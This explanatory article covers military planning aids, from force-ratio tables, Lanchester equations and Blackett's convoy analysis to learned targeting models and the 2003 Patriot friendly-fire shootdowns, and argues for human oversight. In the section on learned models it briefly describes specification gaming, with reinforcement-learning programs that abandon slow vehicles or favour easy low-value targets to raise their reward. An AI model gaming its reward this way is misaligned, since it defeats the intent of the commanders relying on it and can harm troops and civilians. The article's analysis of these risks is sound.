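# Military use of AI for wargaming and tactical planning: how it differs from earlier statistical decision aids and what oversight it needs

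## How staffs plan, wargame and choose targets

Military planning turns an order from a higher headquarters into instructions that units can carry out. A commander does this with a staff of officers, each responsible for one subject, such as intelligence, artillery or supply. Staffs have used calculation for well over a century, some of it based on written formulas such as Lanchester's equations, which relate the losses of two fighting forces to their numbers and firepower. In recent years armed forces have also adopted software whose rules were fitted to data by a computer rather than written by a person. Some of these programs draft plans, some decide the outcomes of practice battles, and some, like the US military's Maven Smart System, propose targets.

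When a commander gets advice from a learned model instead of a written formula, what changes depends largely on where the advice enters the staff's work and what the people involved can still check. This section follows one mission from order to attack to show both.

### A brigade crosses a river

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river within 24 hours and hold the far bank. A brigade has a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, each made up of several companies. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the planning process into seven steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action (complete options for carrying out the mission), analyse them, compare them, get the commander's approval, and write the order.

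The commander should leave subordinate units at least two-thirds of the time to prepare, so the brigade staff gets at most eight of the 24 hours. Its engineers match the river's width and current to the bridging equipment and estimate how fast units can cross. This is the first calculation in the planning, and it matters a great deal because the brigade can fight on the far bank only with what it has already brought over. The U.S. Army describes a crossing as a race between the two sides to mass forces there.

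The staff then sketches two courses of action. In one, the brigade crosses near a town at two sites, against two enemy companies. In the other it crosses upstream at a single site, against one. For each place where the forces will meet, planners work out a force ratio, the strength of one side divided by that of the other, and check it against a table of minimum ratios. The table has 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one, 1 to 3 for a deliberate defence and 18 to 1 for the lead element of a penetration. If each site passes one company an hour, the time to reach the required ratio is

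hours = (required ratio × enemy companies) ÷ (sites × companies per hour)

The town plan needs 3 × 2 = 6 companies, which can cross at two sites in 3 hours. The upstream plan needs only 3 companies, but they have to cross at a single site, so that also takes 3 hours. If the enemy's reserve is 4 hours away, both plans complete the crossing an hour before it can arrive.

Anyone on the staff can redo that sum or dispute a number in it, but that doesn't show that the rule behind it is sound. The guide bases the rule on history, stating that defenders have "over a 51% probability" of beating an attacker about three times as strong. An attacker therefore has slightly worse than even odds at the ratio the table gives as the minimum for a deliberate attack. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, traces the planning ratios to a 1991 Army document, where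 they were meant only for the initial placing of units on the map. Later manuals repeat the rule without making that limit clear.

The table also doesn't settle what to count. According to the Dupuy Institute, American doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, and planners must judge for themselves how much leadership, morale or training adds to a company's strength. *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, by Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski, cites 2024 doctrine under which planners still assess relative combat power while they develop courses of action. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) reports that the Army and the joint staff removed force-level ratios from their counterinsurgency manuals in 2013 and 2014, but the Army's manual for staffs kept the figure of twenty counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents. A written rule can thus remain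 in doctrine after the reasons for it are gone, but critics can find it, date it and challenge it.

The staff then gathers round a map for the wargame, a simulated conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next. In each turn, the side with the initiative describes its action, the other side describes its reaction, and the first side adjusts with a counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and should try, realistically, to win. Suppose this officer has enemy guns shell the crossing sites and close one of them after the first hour. Under the town plan, two companies have crossed by then, but the other four need four more hours on the remaining site, so the enemy reserve arrives before they have all crossed. Under the upstream plan, one company is alone on the far bank. The formula gave three hours for both plans, so it did not show this difference.

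Someone has to decide how each exchange of fire turned out, which is called adjudication. The officer in charge usually estimates casualties by entering each side's strength into a force-ratio calculator, then adjusts the result for factors such as morale. The officer estimates effects on the local population by judgement alone. According to a U.S. Army article, Army schools teach no standard wargame for comparing plans, so staffs rely on ad hoc rules and on whoever happens to like wargames. A machine that takes over adjudication therefore replaces a fairly loose process.

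It would also save time. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to set the scene, the same for the first turn and 30 minutes for each later turn. Wargaming one plan for three turns therefore takes two to two and a half hours. Analysis, comparison and approval together get roughly a third of the staff's eight hours, so the brigade barely has time to wargame one of its two plans properly.

The staff compares the plans by scoring each against criteria the commander has approved. Suppose the town plan would result in 20 casualties and use 10,000 gallons of fuel, and the upstream plan would result in 30 casualties and use 6,000 gallons. Under one of the guide's methods, the best plan on each criterion gets 100 points and the worst gets 0. Each plan is best on one criterion, so they tie at 100. If the staff doubles the weight of casualties, the town plan wins by 200 to 100. That result comes entirely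 from the weight, which a person chose and anyone in the room can see. The U.S. Army warns that simple ranking can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty, and it treats the score table as a starting point for discussion. The commander then picks a plan, changes one, or rejects them all and tells the staff to start again.

### Wargame, simulation and analysis

Officers often use "wargame" and "simulation" loosely, but they are different ways to try out a plan. In a wargame people make the decisions, while in a simulation someone sets the starting conditions and a program works forward from them. A staff with the right software could simulate the river crossing a thousand times, with shells landing at random, and count how often six companies get over before the reserve arrives.

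Analysis means stating the plan as a mathematical problem and solving it. *The Wargaming Commodity Course of Action Automated Analysis Method* (2021), for example, takes the staff's mission analysis as input, converts the wargame into a directed graph (points joined by one-way links) and treats it as a multi-commodity flow problem, in which several kinds of goods share links of limited capacity. For the brigade, the bridges would be the links, and the tanks, infantry and fuel trucks would be the goods. The solution is exact, but it accounts only for the enemy actions that the modeller put into the graph.

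These differences limit what a result can support. Practitioners run wargames to educate players, to give them experience, or to produce findings for a sponsor, and CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, puts the staff's planning wargame in the last group. But a single play produces only one sequence of events, and other players might have produced a different one. Simulating a crossing a thousand times shows how often an outcome occurs in the model, but that frequency is only as good as the model's assumptions about shells and bridges. Staffs also often combine the two methods, as when they use the force-ratio calculator, a small model, inside a game that people play.

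### Choosing targets

While some of the staff plan the crossing, others decide what to attack. Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The US Army's version has four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess), and American joint forces use a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. In both, staffs use the assessment when they start the process again.

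In the "decide" step at the river, the staff puts the enemy artillery that can reach the bridges at the top of a high-payoff target list, which ranks the targets whose loss would help the brigade's plan most. The staff also sets standards for acting on a report, which specify how recent it must be and how large an error in the target's location the chosen weapon can tolerate. A separate no-strike list covers what the law of war or the force's own rules protect. When a drone then finds guns in an orchard, officers check the report against the standards, choose a weapon and a time, and consider who else might be hurt. The law of armed conflict also imposes its own duties on those who plan and approve the attack. After the strike, the officers estimate the physical damage, whether the guns can still fire, and how the loss has affected the enemy's artillery as a whole.

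Targeting involves calculating location errors, weapon effects and likely civilian harm, but ranking targets and approving a strike are matters of judgement. There may be days to consider a planned target, but only minutes before a target of opportunity drives away.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how staffs could use newer software to choose targets. In its scenario, a program combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. After learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only forces already in place. The program returns one with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate, and officers weigh the added risk to civilians against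 the chance that the target escapes.

Software like this is a decision support system, which informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it shapes the decision before the person considers it, since someone who chooses from a list rarely sees what was left out. The same is true of a list that a captain typed up, but the captain can answer questions about it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the system helps the person who decides, and they point to many cases where the system appears to diminish that person's role.

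### Written rules and learned models

Older decision support systems follow written rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's range, which a program can compute from fuel and speed. A person chose the formula, the same input always gives the same output, and anyone can check the answer on paper. The force ratio has its faults, but it works the same way.

A learned model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs came from data or experience. To build one that spots artillery in drone pictures, engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers, show it thousands of labelled pictures, measure the error in each answer and adjust the numbers to reduce it. The finished model may hold millions of numbers but no explicit definition of a gun. Given the picture of the orchard, it might return "artillery, 0.9". That score means a 90% chance of artillery only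 if someone has checked such scores against real guns in similar pictures. Once training stops, the model can be as repeatable as any table, but the reason for a particular answer is hard to recover, which is why Nadibaidze and colleagues write of "black boxes".

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, usually inside a simulator. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that earned more. Developers have to define the reward instead of supplying correct answers, and small mistakes in that definition matter. A program that earns points for each company across the river by the fourth hour may score best by leaving the slow air-defence vehicles behind. Researchers call this specification gaming. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting system that comes to favour low-value targets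 because they are easy to confirm.

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer written prompts. Most versions choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and rewording the question can change the answer further. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how Thad Weist and two officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College saw the effect of wording when they used a language model to umpire a staff wargame. A long, detailed prompt kept tilting results towards their own side, and a shorter one gave outcomes they found more realistic. A language model can also explain its answer in fluent prose, which a force-ratio table cannot, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, so the explanation may not reflect how the answer was produced.

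People using any of these systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the work is moving fast. An officer who sees "artillery, 0.9" may fire on a farm machine, and may never look at the next field because the program marked nothing there.

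### Five questions

For any piece of machine advice, from a ratio in a table to a target on a screen, it is worth asking:

1. Where did the rule come from? Someone may have derived it, drawn it from old battles or fitted it to data, and the 3-to-1 ratio is a reminder that a written rule can have a murky past too.
2. Can a person trace one recommendation back to its inputs? For the crossing time this takes a single line of arithmetic.
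3. Does the same input give the same output? If it does not, a single answer is one draw from a range, and the staff needs to know how wide the range is.
4. What did anyone test it against? Real outcomes are the best evidence and the rarest in war, so tests often rest on a simulator or on the opinion of experienced officers.
5. What does the person who must approve the advice have the time and information to check? A commander with an hour and the staff's worksheets can reopen the whole argument about the town plan. An officer with a moving target, a confidence score and two minutes can do little more than say yes or no.

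## Combat equations and wartime operational research

The force ratios that the brigade staff checked at the river compare two strengths but do not describe how a fight unfolds. During the First World War, M. Osipov and Frederick Lanchester developed equations that do. Osipov derived his from the results of many past battles and published them in a Russian military journal in 1915. Lanchester, an English engineer working independently, published his in a 1916 book. The equations are now named after Lanchester, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes them as still prevalent in combat simulation research, with applications from Iwo Jima to the current war in Ukraine.

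### Lanchester's equations

Lanchester's best-known case is aimed fire. Let A and B be the numbers of units still fighting on the two sides. Each of A's units destroys α enemy units an hour, and each of B's destroys β. Every unit can see a target and moves on to another as soon as it has destroyed the first. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB

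dB/dt = −αA

To find out who wins, divide the first equation by the second. Time drops out, which leaves dA/dB = βB/αA, or αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides gives

αA² − βB² = constant

This quantity stays constant throughout the battle, so if it is positive at the start, only B can fall to zero, and A wins.

Suppose 1,000 units fight 800 and the weapons are equal, so α and β are both 1. The constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When the smaller side has no units left, A² equals 360,000, so the larger side has 600 survivors. With an initial advantage of 200 units, it loses only 400 while destroying all 800, because a side's fighting strength in this model is proportional to the square of its numbers.

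If the smaller side's weapons are 1.5 times as effective, the constant falls to 1,000,000 − 1.5 × 640,000 = 40,000, and the larger side still wins, with 200 left. At 1.6 times, the constant is −24,000, so the larger side is wiped out and the smaller side has √(24,000 ÷ 1.6), or about 122, left. The winner changes at 1.5625. An analyst who knows both headcounts exactly, but knows only that the smaller side's weapons are between 1.5 and 1.6 times as effective, can't say who will win.

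The choice of equation matters as much as the coefficient. Lanchester had a second law for unaimed fire, such as shelling an area without seeing who is in it. There a side's losses also depend on how many of its own units are in the area to be hit, and the quantity that stays constant is αA − βB, without the squares. The same forces then do quite differently:

| Smaller side's weapons | Aimed fire | Unaimed fire |
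|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger side wins, 600 left | Larger side wins, 200 left |
| 1.5 times as effective | Larger side wins, 200 left | Smaller side wins, 133 left |
| 1.6 times as effective | Smaller side wins, 122 left | Smaller side wins, 175 left |

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, values the aimed-fire law mainly for the tactical questions it raises. The law directly supports the old maxim that a commander should almost never divide a force. If a force of 1,000 arrives as two separate groups of 500, an equally armed force of 800 destroys the first group and has about 624 left, then destroys the second and has about 374 left. This calculation assumes that everyone present is fighting all the time. MacKay calls this a constant "bloody mêlée", which a weaker force will try to avoid.

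MacKay also describes a common mistake, in which some instructors convert different weapons into a single count before using the law. For example, they count 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, each worth 30 soldiers, as 1,600 units. But the law squares numbers, not effectiveness. MacKay's formula for mixed forces gives this force a strength of 1,020 × 1,600, or about 1.6 million, while squaring 1,600 gives nearly 2.6 million.

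### Blackett's convoys

Lanchester reasoned from assumptions about fighting, while the British physicist Patrick Blackett started from records. Blackett became the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research in December 1941, after similar work for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command. By the autumn of 1942 German submarines were inflicting heavy losses on merchant shipping in the Atlantic, and his team wanted a remedy that did not require more aircraft.

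According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It treated about 40 merchant ships as the best size and allowed no more than 60. Its rule of thumb for escorts was three warships, plus one for every ten merchant ships. Nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from.

Blackett noticed that the rule contradicted the belief. Under the rule, three convoys of 20 ships need five escorts each, or 15 in total, but a single convoy of 60 ships needs only nine. If the rule kept every convoy equally safe, combining the three would free six escorts, and keeping all 15 with the large convoy would make it safer than the small ones.

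The team then reviewed two years of losses. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. That is roughly 0.8 of a ship per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the large convoys lost no more ships than the small ones, even though they had many more.

A pattern like this can have other causes, and Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist. Over several weeks his team gathered more evidence, some of it from captured submarine crews, and split a merchant ship's risk into three parts:

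- Submarines were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one.
- A submarine's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were for each mile of the convoy's perimeter.
- A submarine that got through sank about the same number of ships either way, because even a small convoy held more targets than it could attack.

Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy while escorts guard its edge, so doubling the ships in a circular convoy at the same spacing lengthens the edge by only about 41%. According to the Naval Submarine League's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, another analyst came up with this geometric explanation after Blackett had already found the statistical pattern. Blackett had checked the pattern by asking himself how he would want his children to cross the Atlantic.

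The Admiralty had reasons to hesitate over large convoys, which were generally slower and put more strain on ports, as Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* points out. After what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", it issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes an earlier mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Appleyard, an electrical engineer then serving in the naval reserve, which the Admiralty printed early in 1918 and ignored.

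*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from a US Navy report on operations research, covers 114 Atlantic convoys between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys with 10 to 29 merchant ships lost an average of 0.9 ships while crossing the danger area, and those with 50 to 69 lost 1.0. Both groups had between six and seven escorts, so better protection is unlikely to explain why the large convoys lost so few ships. The analysts acknowledged that there were too few losses for the statistics to be beyond question, but they still estimated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy ran about a tenth of the risk of one in a 30-ship convoy. The evidence for that estimate was weaker, because no convoy in the count had more than 69 ships and the estimate also assumed more escorts and more air cover for each large convoy.

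The Allies enlarged the convoys at about the same time as they brought long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar into the Atlantic, so nobody can credit the improvement in 1943 to convoy size alone. But the Admiralty needed only to know whether its own records supported its belief in small convoys, and they did not.

### How well the equations fit real battles

Combat equations needed the same treatment, if only because the written rules disagree. Under the aimed-fire law, an attacker with three times the defender's numbers loses only if each defender is more than nine times as effective. The Army's planning guide gives the defender slightly better than even odds when the attacker is about three times as strong. Both rules can be right about the same fight only if defending makes each soldier about nine times as effective.

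Lanchester's laws could not be tested for a long time because most old records give only the strengths at the beginning and end of a battle, and one such pair fits the aimed-fire and unaimed-fire laws equally well. Distinguishing the laws requires daily figures for both sides. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) dates the two main databases to 1989, for the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944, and 1996, for the battle of Kursk in 1943.

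The best early evidence came from J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, which found a reasonable match between calculated and actual American casualties. The Dupuy Institute also mentions work on Korean War battles in which analysts made the simulated units follow the tactics the real units had used. Calculated casualties then came within 1 to 13% of the real ones. That is a good result, but a planner doesn't know in advance what tactics both sides will use.

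Daily data from the Ardennes campaign gave Lanchester's laws less support. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews several analyses of the campaign. Jerome Bracken used ten days of data and favoured the unaimed-fire law. Dean Hartley used all 32 days and favoured a mixture of that law and a third, the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither of Lanchester's two laws fitted. Pincombe and colleagues interpret his result as support for the logarithmic law.

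R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the day-to-day variation in losses that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average loss every day scores 0. For Kursk, Thomas Lucas and John Dinges counted only the troops fighting each day and got 0.62 for the unaimed-fire law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the aimed-fire law. They then divided the battle into phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending or withdrawing, and all three laws rose to about 0.8. A model with no Lanchester law, which simply predicted the average loss for each phase, also scored about 0.8, so knowing the type of fighting explained the losses about as well as the equations did.

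Lucas and Turkes (2004) explained in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* why earlier analysts had disagreed. They found that many versions of the equations fit the data about equally well, though none fit very well, and that any of the basic laws gives about the same result if the analyst picks the right coefficients after the battle. When the analyst has to pick them before the battle, the choice of law and coefficients can change the predicted winner, as the example of 1,000 against 800 shows.

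Pincombe and colleagues tested the Kursk data in another way. If the aimed-fire law held, Soviet losses relative to German losses should have been lower on days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans. Relative Soviet losses were higher on those days, with a correlation of 0.70. The researchers consider the possibility that commanders commit more troops where they expect heavier fighting, but doubt that this accounts for the whole result. They also found that from the fourth day of the battle, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action, although Lanchester's laws treat the number of soldiers as the number of shooters.

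In newer work, the aimed-fire law still fits the Kursk data poorly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports negative R² values there, which means that predicting the average every day would have been more accurate. At Iwo Jima, in one of the paper's three test scenarios, the old law scored about as well as the paper's new model. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data compiled by the institute and its predecessors, and reports that none established the aimed-fire law. The institute's founder, Trevor Dupuy, promoted a rival model, but eight of the nine tests did not involve it.

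Still, these results don't show that the law is wrong for every fight. MacKay points out that the law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, that people rarely collect good daily figures in those conditions, and that battles with good figures are more likely to be a string of smaller engagements. The law may well describe an hour of tank fire across open ground, but the evidence for using it to forecast a campaign is much weaker.

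### The base of sand

Armed forces still used equations like these in large computer models, which people inside the profession had criticised for years. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch of RAND, an American research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical research. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, wrote in a 1980 report that the scientific understanding of conventional war was "in a relatively primitive state".

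The best-known complaint about combat models is *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), by Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It argued that the Pentagon was becoming critically dependent on these models while taking far too little interest in whether they were right. The criticism came from within the field, since the paper grew out of a small workshop in December 1989 at which everyone had designed, built and used military models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the paper.

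Critics charged that almost nobody was paid to find out whether the assumptions were true. Organisations spent heavily on lists of enemy units and little on data about how combat works. They could accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because it matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Detailed models used parameters that no one had measured and often produced loss rates far higher than any in history.

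In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts, policymakers asked how few divisions could still hold the front in central Europe. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and at first the presenters neither discussed the uncertainty nor acknowledged that they disagreed. In November 1990, the United States was considering a ground offensive to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, but most of the analytic community had models that dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

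Davis and Blumenthal still saw value in models. They wrote that history shows no relationship between raw force ratios and who wins, but that the outcomes begin to make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Some of those values may be unknown before a battle, so such models are better at explaining the result afterwards than at predicting it.

They proposed an Office of Military Science to fund historical research, experiments, a journal and open comparisons between models. Its budget would start small and grow to about $30 million a year. They opposed having the office certify models as valid. They argued that no one could prove a complex combat model correct, and that official approval would protect "blessed" models from criticism and help agencies undermine their rivals.

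In response, the Pentagon had set up an interim office for modelling and simulation by February 1991 and had commissioned a study to draft a charter for a permanent one. Davis and Blumenthal thought this might lead to the kind of office they had in mind, but judged the efforts so far insufficient. DARPA also funded research on one of their technical concerns, how to connect detailed models with simpler ones, and *Variable-Resolution Combat Modeling* (Davis and Huber, 1992) set out ways to build models that can work at several levels of detail.

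Progress on the evidence was slower. When the Pentagon was designing a new model called JWARS, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained in *Combat Modeling Issues* that debates over how to represent combat had not converged and that people too often argued over labels such as "Lanchester". In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) was still urging modellers to take uncertainty and human factors seriously from the outset, which he noted ran against common practice in the organisations concerned. The extent of the problem was still in dispute almost thirty years after the "base of sand" paper. In December 2018 three analysts published a partial rebuttal of the Dupuy Institute's account of it in *Phalanx*, the magazine of the Military Operations Research Society. The Dupuy Institute maintains that modellers have long known of the problem and been slow to deal with it.

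### Reading the assumptions and changing them

Critics can check the calculations in a written aid. The American convoy chapter warns that very large convoys keep ships waiting in port. In its example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. The chapter says this cuts the cargo carried by 20%, but the round trip grows from 25 days to 30, so the cut is a little under 17%. Anyone can find the error, correct it and see whether large convoys are still worthwhile. Someone who doubts the 20-day figure can redo the calculation with 17.

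This depends on the rule being short enough to read, or at least on someone taking the trouble to read it. Davis and Blumenthal warned in 1991 that people who had not helped build the big simulations were increasingly using them as "black boxes", with little idea of how they worked. A program with thousands of written rules can be as opaque to the officer using it as a learned model, although an analyst with enough time and access to the code can still trace a result to the line that produced it.

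Changing an assumption and rerunning the model shows how much the answer depends on that assumption, but not what the true value is. Finding the true value requires records of actual combat, like the loss records Blackett's team examined, and for land combat these are few and people interpret them differently. The same limit applies to later tools built on combat models or damage tables, from collateral damage estimates to simulators in which programs learn to fight by reinforcement learning.

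Davis and Blumenthal report that many of the large wargames of their day relied on models with unexamined assumptions, which understated how much attackers gain from surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks. Officers who played these games learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers, and playing again with different forces could have taught them the same lesson.

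## Automated aids before machine learning: Patriot and collateral damage estimates

Admirals had weeks to debate Blackett's convoy figures. By the 1980s, the US Army had Patriot, a ground-based air defence system whose operators had about a minute to consider advice generated from written rules. Its radar follows objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire missiles at the ones classed as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had largely acted as the Army had trained them to.

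American forces also use a slower, written method for estimating how many civilians a strike will hurt. Its users usually have more time to check the estimate, but it covers less than it seems to.

### How Patriot classified a track

The Patriot computer compares an object's flight path with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. The battery also sends the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object does not answer and its flight path matches the criteria for a missile, the operator sees the symbol for an enemy missile.

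Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in Patriot's semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can change how an engagement proceeds.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, firing on a doubtful track might be a reasonable risk. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

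That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to fire at Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war overconfident, then cut training and staffed its consoles with less experienced crews. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on the automatic mode. Hawley took part in these events and wrote his account long afterwards, but the official inquiries support much of it.

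### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's finding that Patriot's stored criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

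Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board found that this omission made the accident more likely.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats and covered little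 about false alarms.

Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but concluded that the rules themselves were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

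### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. Hawley reports that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone had taken a second look and returned it to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant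 Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track and the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared its target, it searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the jet instead.

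Further evidence suggests that false tracks were a problem. *60 Minutes* interviewed Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, and *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes his description of crews who saw incoming missiles that "didn't exist at all in time and space". In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol hypothesized that two similar radars tracking the same object in the same mode could create a ghost target.

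The two accounts of the F/A-18 are hard to reconcile. According to Central Command, operators misidentified a real aircraft and chose to fire. According to Hawley, they reacted to a phantom target and fired by accident. The added check failed in both accounts. If Central Command is right, people treated a second battery as independent confirmation, although two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can easily make the same error. If Hawley is right, the check depended on one officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

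### Rare errors and tired operators

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and identified three main shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

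Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were on watch. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and two fatal mistakes would be a rate of less than one in a million. But Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, nine of them real missiles and two of them friendly aircraft, so almost one in five engagements was wrong. An operator who knew only that the system hardly ever misidentified friendly aircraft would have trusted the missile symbol far too much.

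The Army knew about some of these weaknesses before the war. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing acknowledged that the system had positively identified too few aircraft in exercises and tests in the region. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said that joint tests had found communications problems in identifying friend and foe as far back as the early 1990s. The briefing recommended running Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units".

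The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley is less hopeful about what operators can do. He recalls an Army general describing their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to work out what is happening when it goes wrong. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

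The Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications and added oversight of engagement decisions. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

The US Navy had a comparable accident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticing friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming anti-ship missile. A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" soon followed. Janes reports that Navy investigators found many causes and contributing factors in this and three other incidents on the same deployment, so it would be wrong to blame automation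 alone.

### What written rules did for the inquiries

ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, contrasts modern learned models with Patriot's fixed if-then rules, which engineers can in principle trace after an accident. This helped the Tornado inquiry, because the board could find the criteria Patriot used to identify an anti-radiation missile, see why a descending jet met them, and describe better ones.

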